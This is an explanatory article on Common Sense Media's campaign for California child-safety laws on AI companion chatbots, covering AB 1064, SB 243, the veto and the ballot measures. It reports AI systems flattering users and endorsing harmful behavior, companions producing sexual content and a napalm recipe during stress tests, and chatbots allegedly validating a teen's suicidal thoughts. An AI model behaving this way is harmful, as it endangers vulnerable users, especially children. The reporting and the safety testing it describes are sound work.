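# Jim Steyer and Common Sense Media's campaign for AI child safety laws

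## Jim Steyer's case against AI companions for children

Jim Steyer is an American lawyer and child advocate who founded Common Sense Media, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2003 and still runs it. He previously worked as a civil rights attorney at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and started the advocacy group Children Now, and he has taught at Stanford University since the late 1980s. Parents know Common Sense Media mostly for its ratings, which recommend a minimum age for films, games, books and apps. It also surveys children about their media use and lobbies for laws, many of them in California. It championed a 2005 state law against selling violent video games to minors, which the US Supreme Court later struck down, and backed California's 2018 consumer privacy act, which took effect in 2020.

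In 2025 Steyer began campaigning on AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or therapist. He argues that nobody under 18 should use them in their present form, and he has pursued that aim through a bill and a ballot initiative in California. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted companions for minors. As sponsor, the group proposed the bill and organized support for it, while a legislator carried it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Early in 2026 the group joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in backing the initiative, a proposed law that goes to a statewide vote, bypassing the legislature, if enough voters sign a petition.

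### What counts as a companion

SB 243, a 2025 California law, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, workplace tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices. An operator is the company that makes a companion chatbot available to people in California.

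Character.AI, Replika and Nomi clearly qualify, since their makers market them as friends, lovers or mentors. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are less obvious cases, but the definition depends on what a system can do, however its maker advertises it. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, explains that general assistants can qualify because they often write in the first person, use the language of emotion, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advertised that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". A fourteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT about fractions and then about a quarrel with her mother may be using it as both a homework tool and a companion chatbot.

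This flattery, called sycophancy, results from how developers train these systems. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. People then judge its answers, and the developers adjust the model toward the answers people found helpful. People tend to like being agreed with, so the adjustment rewards agreement along with usefulness, even if nobody intends it to.

Companies do have a reason to leave sycophancy in place, because users come to trust sycophantic systems more and want more of them. Cheng and colleagues, computer scientists at Stanford, reported this in a study published in *Science* in March 2026, which the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites. They also found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did. After a single exchange with a sycophantic system,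 participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were right. The study is good evidence about the effects of one exchange, but weaker evidence about how months of daily use affect a child.

### The argument

Steyer's argument starts from social media, where he believes children were harmed because lawmakers waited to act. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), he said technology companies are repeating their "move fast and break things" playbook, and that this time they are breaking "our kids' lives". When the state senate passed AB 1064 that September, Common Sense Media (2025) pointed to two Meta whistleblowers who had just told a US Senate subcommittee that the company suppressed research into its harms to children.

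AI is spreading among teens at least as fast as social media did. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), about 73% of online American teens were on social networks by 2009, six years after Myspace launched. Generative AI reached seven in ten teens less than two years after ChatGPT's release, though the group warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable. "The guardrails simply haven't caught up," Steyer said when Common Sense Media (2026) released the survey. This evidence supports a claim about speed, so the case that AI harms children depends on the rest of his argument.

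Steyer bases part of his case on young people's attachment to AI companions. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), he said companions arrived when "kids and teens have never felt more alone" and described a generation "replacing human connection with machines". The group's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) argues that adolescents are still forming an identity and learning how relationships work, and that a companion that validates them instead of challenging them meets that need too easily. It also argues that their developing brains make them particularly susceptible. Its survey offers modest support, finding that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted a companion's advice "quite a bit" or "completely", compared with 20% of older teens.

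Steyer has also called on the industry to adopt "robust safety measures", in Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content*. But he thinks what companies do voluntarily falls short, and age limits are his simplest example. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) from the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research and testing arm. Many companion apps have only asked users how old they are. Steyer's group wants age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age.

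After several lawsuits, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18. OpenAI announced parental controls after the family of a boy who had died sued it, and Meta, Google and Snap also added restrictions. To Steyer's side, this shows that companies act when they are sued. A skeptic could answer that Character.AI adopted the rule he wanted without a law requiring it. The example of xAI's chatbot Grok supports Steyer's case more strongly. xAI launched a filtered "Kids Mode" in August 2025, but the following January testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute still rated Grok an unacceptable risk for young people.

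Steyer's last argument is about who should make the rules. In a July statement (Common Sense Media, 2025), he complained that "DC politicians are trying to tie states' hands on AI safety laws". He argued that progress in California mattered even more if Washington would neither regulate AI nor let states do so.

### How many children, and how often

In 2025, Steyer repeatedly cited the figure "three in four," which comes from Robb and Mann's survey of teens' use of AI companions. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 for the survey in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, about a third at least a few times a week, and 13% daily.

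Steyer shifted to the present tense when he said in July that "3 in 4 teens are using social AI companions" and in September that "Three in four teens use AI companions." The survey does not support either statement, because about half of the teens in it used companions regularly.

Even the 72% is probably too high. NORC told respondents that AI companions were "like digital friends or characters", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this definition included ChatGPT and Claude when teens used them that way. Michael Robb, the report's lead author, told Education Week (2025) that the percentage was so high he wondered whether some teens had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought it was "likely still a lot of kids".

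An outside survey from that autumn gives some support to his doubt. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teens of the same ages for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025). According to HispanicAd's summary of the Pew report (2025), 64% used chatbots of any kind, and about three in ten used them daily. The questions differed, but it is hard to see how more teens could have used companions than chatbots. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection preferred a lower estimate from Minnesota's attorney general that roughly half of teens use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily.

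Another much-quoted finding from the 2025 survey is that 31% of teens find talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to friends, while 67% find it less satisfying. NORC asked every teen in the survey, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so some of them were guessing.

The rest of the survey is less alarming than Steyer's language. A third of teens used companions for something social: practicing conversation (18%), emotional support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) or romance (8%). A larger share, 46%, thought of companions as tools. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions and 6% spent less. Robb and Mann concluded that most teens do not treat companions as substitutes for people, though on the day they published this, Steyer talked about a generation replacing human connection with machines.

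Worryingly, however, a third of users had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person, and 24% had shared personal information such as their real name, location or secrets.

For the June 2026 survey the polling firm SSRS reached 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 through parents on its panel, as SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains. It covered AI of every sort, including the summaries at the top of search results, so its headline figure of 86% has little to do with companionship. The narrower answers are more useful:

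- 37% of the children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.
- A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.
- Only 5% of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot first. Most would go to a trusted adult (56%) or a friend (32%).

Another survey, which the Youth AI Safety Institute published in October 2026, also shows that more teens have tried AI than rely on it. It found that 77% of American teens had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teens who had used it enjoyed it "a lot".

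### Stress tests and lawsuits

Steyer's evidence that AI companions are unsafe comes largely from his own organization's risk assessments. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, human experts carry these out by holding long conversations with a product, acting out situations a young person might bring to it, and trying to get past its safeguards. Robb and Mann report that when Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika in 2025, the testers easily drew out sexual material, offensive stereotypes and advice that could have killed someone who followed it. One companion gave a recipe for napalm. The group judged the risk to under-18s unacceptable.

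Common Sense Media's testers do not fail every product, which is a point in favor of their method. In March 2026 they rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk, while they gave Google's AI search features the same bottom rating as Grok.

A test of this kind can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often an ordinary child who isn't trying to break it will get the same answer. The surveys come closer to measuring that. In 2025, 34% of companion users said a companion had made them uncomfortable, most of them only once or twice. In 2026, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Both figures could be too low, since a child may not recognize a bad answer as bad. Neither figure measures how often children receive life-threatening advice.

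Steyer repeatedly cites three teenagers who died by suicide and whose families allege that chatbots played a part in their deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became emotionally attached to an AI companion, and his death led to a lawsuit against Character.AI. Juliana Peralta, 13, of Colorado, died in November 2023 after months of conversations on the same service. Her family alleges that its chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and engaged her in sexual talk. Adam Raine, 16, of Orange County, California, died in April 2025. According to the complaint over his death, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

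A complaint gives one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. Chat logs are still better evidence than many such cases have, because they preserve what the product wrote. They cannot establish whether the teenager would have lived without it. About two-thirds of American teens use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide will have confided in one, regardless of how chatbots behave. Common Sense Media has described the connection inconsistently. On September 10, 2025, it wrote of suicides "related to" the use of AI for companionship. Twelve days later it wrote that teens had died "after confiding in AI", which describes only the order of events.

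Raine's case also explains why the legal definition is so broad. He was using a general-purpose assistant, which a law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered.

### Which way the harm runs

A survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital found much the same pattern as Common Sense Media's own surveys. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that they were lonelier than those who had not. As with Common Sense Media's surveys, the researchers could not tell whether loneliness drove young people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion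 must have had one too.

The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Those who turned to AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). JED's head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned that distressed students may be more likely to turn to AI. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI rarely or never. The group gave the same caution about its results.

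Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who took no part in the JED survey, told NPR that early data suggest children with worse mental health seek AI out, and that using it may then make them worse. If that is right, companions appeal most to the children they are most likely to harm, which is close to what Steyer has been saying. But the evidence is preliminary, and one-off surveys of any size cannot settle the question. Answering it would take studies that follow the same children over time, or that ask some of them to stop using AI and compare the results.

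The evidence for benefits is also mostly self-reported. Researchers quoted by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection say companions offer comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment, and find that they often exist alongside human relationships instead of replacing them. They also warn that a relationship that demands nothing in return may teach young people to expect too much of others. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of users said they had applied social skills from companions in real life, most often how to start a conversation. Of the lonely children in the 2026 survey who had talked to AI about their feelings, 48% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Some of this use looks trivial. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" because he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test.

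In June 2026, Common Sense Media wrote in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* that its research "is clear that AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18". The surveys can't support that claim, and the stress tests support only part of it, by showing what the products can do. The group states its position better on the web page for its 2025 survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, where it calls for "not panic, but precaution" and says the dangers of companions outweigh their promise "at least in their current form". Robb and Mann reason that because so many teens have tried these products, harm to even a small percentage means a large number of children.

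The same arithmetic applies to the teens who benefit from companions. Robb and Mann partly concede this, since they also ask companies to support features such as conversation practice for the socially anxious. Steyer and his critics therefore disagree partly about who should bear the burden of proof while the research is unfinished. Steyer would keep companions away from minors until their makers can show that the products are safe.

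## AB 1064, the 2025 bill and Newsom's veto

Common Sense Media first tried to put that burden on companies through AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic state Assembly member, introduced it on February 20, 2025. The bill originally would have regulated almost any AI product that children were likely to use, but by September it covered only companion chatbots.

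### From a standards board to a single prohibition

The February bill would have set up a state board to assess and regulate children's AI, according to Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office (*Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children*, 2025). In a statement that Contra Costa News printed, Steyer called it "the most significant legislation ever introduced" to protect young users of AI.

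The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April staff analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), describes how the board would have worked. The governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each have appointed three of its nine members. By 2028 the board would have written rules sorting products into four risk levels, modeled on those in the European Union's AI Act. Developers would have had to keep children away from products in the top level, which included some companion chatbots. High-risk products, such as software that grades students or aims advertisements at them, would have needed assessments before and after release. Companies would also have had to register and label their products, report incidents and submit to outside audits. A product in the top level could still have reached children if their health or safety required it, so the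 staff concluded that "no AI product is truly banned under the bill".

In May, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills cost. The amendments removed the board, along with the risk levels, registry and audits. Common Sense Media and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, attributed the change to the state's "current fiscal challenges" in a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2025).

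The remaining text directly prohibited making or using certain "covered products" intended for children. These included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behavior. They also included AI systems that collected children's biometric data, gave children social scores, assessed their emotions or scraped images of their faces from the internet, with some exceptions for consent and medical care. The Assembly passed this version on June 2 by 59 votes to 12.

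In July Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop a requirement that developers get consent before training AI on a child's personal information. The industry had objected that developers train on internet data in bulk and cannot review each piece. Amendments on September 5 removed the last limit on training and the whistleblower protections, and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) states that opponents had raised concerns about several of these provisions.

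Amendments in September arguably widened the range of chatbots the bill covered. The August 29 text covered only chatbots with a persona that offered companionship or claimed to provide therapy, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The amendments replaced that definition with one based on a New York law, which required no such persona. Assembly staff read the new wording as covering general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, including the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used. Steyer's side could hardly have accepted a definition that excluded Raine's case, but the wider definition gave opponents their best argument.

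### What the final bill prohibited

*CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in the AI legislation database AGORA, reproduces the bill's final text. The bill defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering the user's past sessions and preferences to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excluded customer-service bots, internal workplace tools and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

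An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 in California unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal thinking, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult;
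- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the safeguards above.

Before January 1, 2027, the prohibition would have applied only when the operator actually knew that a user was a child. From that date, the operator would have needed to reasonably determine that a user was not a child, which in practice meant some form of age assurance.

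The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation and a court order to stop it. The bill also had a private right of action, which let a child who suffered actual harm, or the child's parent, sue the company for compensation, punitive damages and legal fees.

### SB 243 and the split among its supporters

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, carried the rival bill, SB 243, which requires less of operators. They must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.

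Some of SB 243's duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in 2026. The operator must then tell the user that they are talking to AI, and repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. That wording might not cover erotic role-play in text, whereas AB 1064 named erotic interactions. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

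Common Sense Media at first supported both bills. The July version of SB 243 required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use, but the final law omits this requirement. Other late amendments removed outside audits, exempted video games and smart speakers, and delayed some duties. Common Sense Media withdrew its support days before the final vote, as did the advocacy group Tech Oversight and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. CalMatters, a news site that covers state politics, reported that the child safety groups thought the changes conceded too much to the industry. In a letter to lawmakers, the pediatricians warned that such a weak law could make parents believe their children were protected when they were not.

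The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, moved the opposite way, from opposing SB 243 to supporting it. Cristiano Lima-Strong of Tech Policy Press reported on these shifts in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025). Two people told him that Newsom's office had helped shape the late amendments. Padilla told him that he too would have liked the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody until the governor signs it. Steyer called AB 1064 "the bill that matters". Newsom could have signed both bills, since they could have operated together and each author supported the other's bill.

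### Would a homework chatbot have been legal?

Opponents argued that AB 1064 would in practice bar minors from AI. But the bill would not have treated a homework chatbot as a companion chatbot just because it remembered which algebra problems a fourteen-year-old got wrong. If the chatbot kept to schoolwork and never asked about feelings, it would lack the other two features in the definition, and its operator would not have to prove anything. The company therefore would not need the exclusion for research and technical assistance, which might not have applied because it did not mention teaching.

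The tutor would probably be a companion chatbot if the company made it friendly enough to discuss the student's feelings over time. For example, it might open a session by recalling that she was nervous about Friday's test and asking how she feels today. Over the following weeks, they might return to her nerves and then talk about her parents' reaction to her grades.

Its operator would then have to show that it was not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. The company could train the model to refuse, filter its replies, alert an adult when the student mentioned hurting herself, and pay testers to spend weeks trying to get past these safeguards. Good results would show that failures were rare but not that they were impossible, because the model composes each reply anew and nobody can test every conversation. The bill's own findings also declared that safeguards work less well in long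 conversations and when users express distress indirectly, so a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a failure.

The answer depends on what "foreseeably capable" means, which the bill did not define. If a court had asked only whether someone could anticipate a harmful reply, no tutor built on a language model would have passed. A carefully tested tutor might have passed if the court had instead asked whether a harmful reply was reasonably to be expected from that product with its safeguards working. Bauer-Kahan described the goal as chatbots that are "safe by design", which fits the more lenient reading. The board that legislators dropped in May could have settled the question by writing a standard. Without one, a company facing $25,000 per violation and punitive damages might not have wanted to leave the question to a court.

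The tutor's developer could have avoided the bill's restrictions by stopping the tutor from asking about feelings unprompted. That isn't foolproof, since a language model can ask such a question without anyone intending it, but it is far easier than proving that the tutor could never encourage self-harm. OpenAI could have made the same change to ChatGPT for minors.

AB 1064 could well have worked as a ban on minors' use of chatbots with all three features, at least until a court adopted the lenient reading. It would therefore not have banned all chatbots for minors, or even all chatbots that remember them. Steyer largely intended the bill to keep minors away from chatbots that combined the three features.

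### The industry's objections

CCIA thought the definition would cover far more than this. In a letter asking Newsom for a veto, which TechNet and three other business groups also signed, CCIA (2025) argued that nearly every chatbot remembers its users and will discuss personal matters. That left unprompted emotional questions as the only real limit, and the bill did not define "emotion-based". CCIA suggested that even asking whether a user needed anything might count, because a desire is an emotion. That example is a stretch, but its other one, a chatbot that prompts children to write in a journal about their mental state, is harder to dismiss, because such a tool could be useful and would plainly ask about emotions.

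Parts of the letter addressed an outdated version of the bill. CCIA warned about technical-support chatbots, although the final text excluded customer service and technical assistance. It also criticized a limit to products "intended to be used" by children, which the September amendments had removed. CCIA estimated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue, but it assumed that the state would miss most of AI's economic benefits, which is an unlikely result of a law about minors' chatbots.

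The opponents had a stronger case against the clause about validation and accuracy. They asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. A kind answer might put the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of the facts, and the bill made no exception for such answers. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that critics also complained that companies and regulators would have to become arbiters of fact. The drafters were targeting sycophancy that encourages a child's delusion or dangerous plan, but their wording covered much more.

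Both trade groups also warned that students would lose tutors, translation tools and language-learning aids. The best evidence for this was a study the opponents described in April, in which a chatbot talked with elementary students about books. The chatbot asked how the children felt about a book and described simulated feelings of its own. The children felt a social connection to it and saw more value in the reading activity than a control group did. That is a benefit, though the opponents reported no gain in how well the children read. Under the final bill, such a chatbot could have qualified as a companion if it also remembered the children and discussed their lives.

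Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan replied in her office's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* that the bill was "not going after these learning benefits". The homework example mostly supports her claim for tools that stay on their subject, but it gives less assurance about tools that work partly by acting like a friend.

### Minors' right to receive information

CCIA also argued that the bill was probably unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, and this protection extends to minors. In its *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators before the June vote, CCIA compared AB 1064 to the violent video game law that Common Sense Media had championed and the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in 2011. This was the second time Steyer had faced the objection. CCIA added that 16- and 17-year-olds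 have stronger rights than younger children, and that vague wording would lead operators to block lawful speech. In its August 2025 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, it predicted that operators would resort to intrusive age checks because some children will always pretend to be adults.

The Assembly committee's staff, who were assessing a bill by their own chair, Bauer-Kahan, had answered an earlier form of this argument in April. They left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, writing "insofar as the outputs of GenAI may be considered speech". If it is, they argued, the restrictions were content-neutral, meaning they did not single out speech for its message. They compared the limits on chatbot therapy to laws against practicing therapy without a license. Courts routinely uphold such laws for adults, they wrote, even though adults have stronger free-speech rights than children.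 They also cited *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 decision that upheld a law against selling pornography to minors.

This answer is strongest on therapy and erotic chat. It is weaker on other parts of the final list, which legislators wrote months later. The rule against putting validation ahead of factual accuracy is hard to call content-neutral, because whether a chatbot breaks it depends entirely on what it tells the child. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court also refused to extend *Ginsberg* from sexual material to violence. CCIA's argument does not depend on machines having free-speech rights, because the right it invoked belongs to the child.

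But *Brown* is not a perfect match either, because a video game is a finished work sold to anyone who wants it, while a companion chatbot learns about one child and adjusts its replies. A court might treat that personalization more as the conduct of a product than as the publication of ideas. No court ruled on AB 1064 because Newsom vetoed it.

### The lobbying

Lima-Strong's review of state disclosures for the first half of 2025 gives spending figures for trade and advocacy groups, not for individual companies. Google, Apple and Amazon help fund the Chamber of Progress, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to TechNet. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator led the American Innovators Network.

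| Group | Lobbying, January–June 2025 | Bills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 | AB 1064, SB 243 and many others |
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 | AB 1064, SB 243 and many others |
| Common Sense Media | over $94,000 | AB 1064 and others |
| CCIA | $60,000 | AB 1064, SB 243 and many others |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | AB 1064, SB 243 and many others |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | included AB 1064 and SB 243 |

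The four industry groups together outspent the two advocacy groups by about five to one, though the totals don't show how much went toward AB 1064. These totals exclude advertising. In the three months before late September, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads about California politics, including more than two dozen ads against AB 1064. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads opposing the bill.

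Common Sense Media later blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the veto. The disclosed sums total well under $1 million, even with the ads, but they exclude the third quarter, when the legislature passed the bill and lobbying probably peaked. The group's figure could therefore be right.

### The veto

AB 1064 passed 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly's final vote before going to Newsom. Attorney General Rob Bonta supported it. Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had called for regulation at an August event that Common Sense Media co-hosted, saying "otherwise we're going to lose more kids".

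Newsday (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, hours after he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported its goal, but he objected that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that adolescents need to learn how AI works and how to recognize its biases and mistakes, and that the state could not prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them from using it.

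This was close to the argument the trade groups had been making, and Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) described the outcome as largely a win for them. Newsom did not discuss whether operators could have avoided the restrictions by redesigning their chatbots. He also overstated SB 243's protections. He wrote that it required operators to prevent sexually explicit material, but it requires only reasonable measures against certain kinds.

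Newsom promised to work with the legislature on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI in a safe, age-appropriate way. He did not say which parts of AB 1064 he could accept. Four days later, Axios reported that it was still unclear what changes would satisfy him. Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but they did not override this one.

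Steyer called the veto "deeply disappointing" in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) and said Newsom had been under "tremendous pressure" from the industry. He also thanked the parents, teens and other advocates who had helped win online safety laws that Newsom had just signed. He said his group would strengthen AB 1064 that fall and try to get it through the legislature quickly in 2026. Within three months, the group was also pursuing a ballot initiative, which would not need Newsom's signature.

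## The rival ballot measures and the deal with OpenAI

Steyer filed the initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, on October 22, 2025, nine days after the veto. It repeated most of AB 1064's rules on companion chatbots and restored much of what legislators had cut from the bill before it reached Newsom.

### The California Kids AI Safety Act

The restored provisions would have the attorney general sort AI products for children into four risk levels, according to *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The first version of AB 1064 had given that job to a state board. The provisions would also require developers to register and label their products, undergo outside audits, and get consent before training AI on what children type.

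A child who suffered actual harm from an AI product or a social media platform could also sue for $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or three times the actual damages, whichever was greater.

Steyer added two provisions about schools: an AI literacy curriculum and a ban on student smartphones. The ban also covered smartwatches and tablets, according to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2025). A 2024 state law already required schools to limit or prohibit phones by July 2026, so the ban would have changed less than the chatbot rules.

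On December 26 the Secretary of State gave Steyer 180 days to collect signatures from 546,651 voters. The governor can't veto an initiative, but most initiatives fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that of the 2,152 initiatives Californians have proposed since 1911, only 19% gathered enough signatures, and voters approved 35% of those that reached the ballot. Steyer said his group's polling showed overwhelming support in both parties for stronger protections. Klaus and colleagues had found less alarm that summer, when 46% of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not, though people can favor a law without worrying about their own families.

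### OpenAI's competing measure

By late December Steyer also faced a rival measure, which Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer acting for OpenAI, had filed on December 5. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) repeated SB 243 almost word for word. SB 243 was due to take effect in January anyway, so the measure would have given children almost no new protection. It would also have made the existing rules harder to strengthen, because the legislature could then have amended them only by a two-thirds vote.

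A clause about competing measures threatened Steyer more directly. If voters approved both measures, the one with more votes would take effect and the other would be void. Hiltachk named Steyer's measure in the clause. If 55% of voters had approved Steyer's measure and 60% had approved OpenAI's, Steyer would have ended up with SB 243 despite winning a majority. This could easily have happened, since people who wanted any protection for children could vote for both, while people who thought Steyer's measure went too far could vote for OpenAI's alone.

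Steyer's measure had a similar clause, according to CalMatters. But he had more to lose than OpenAI if both measures failed, because SB 243 would remain in force and OpenAI was proposing little beyond it. Voter confusion would probably have helped OpenAI too, because Californians tend to vote no when they are unsure about a measure.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, said in his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections and Announces Legislation* that OpenAI had "cynically designed" its initiative to hijack his law, which he had meant only as a first step. He promised to strengthen the law through SB 300, which would require stricter age verification and a broader ban on sexually explicit material for minors.

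### The merged act

On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they would drop their separate measures and back one together, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. "We wrote this initiative to protect kids, and we welcome OpenAI's full support," Steyer said in the announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers submitted the text to the state as an amendment to OpenAI's own initiative (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026).

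| | Steyer's measure | OpenAI's first measure | Merged act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Barred if they behaved in listed harmful ways | Allowed, with SB 243's safeguards | Allowed, with more safeguards |
| Assessing risk | Attorney general sets four risk levels | No rule | Companies assess their own products every year |
| Outside audits | Required | No rule | Required |
| Selling children's data | Only with consent | No rule | Only with parental consent |
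| Training AI on children's data | Only with consent | No rule | Parents can turn it off |
| Lawsuits by families | $5,000 per violation up to $1 million, or triple damages | $1,000 per violation or actual damages | Only over SB 243's original duties |
| Smartphones at school | Banned | No rule | No rule |

The merged act went further than AB 1064 in one respect, because it covered any publicly available AI system that mainly simulates human conversation and adapts over several exchanges, whether or not the system asks about feelings. It therefore clearly covered ChatGPT. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings when they could not tell, follow a crisis protocol for suicidal children, and alert parents whose accounts were linked to a child's. Parents could also limit a child's time and turn off the chatbot's memory. Government Technology's *Statewide AI Safety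 Measure Emerges for California Youth* reports that Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, argued that the memory control mattered because the risks of dependency and manipulation grow over time.

But Steyer gave up AB 1064's central ban, on companions that were foreseeably capable of harming minors. Under the merged act, a company could offer such a companion and take "reasonable" measures against some of the harms. Besides the smartphone ban, Common Sense Media dropped the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. The merged act instead required companies to take reasonable steps against explicit content that was inappropriate for a child's stage of development. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programs, told reporters that the new measure had "the same intent" as the original. But it no longer included Steyer's main demand, that companies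 show a companion was safe before offering it to children.

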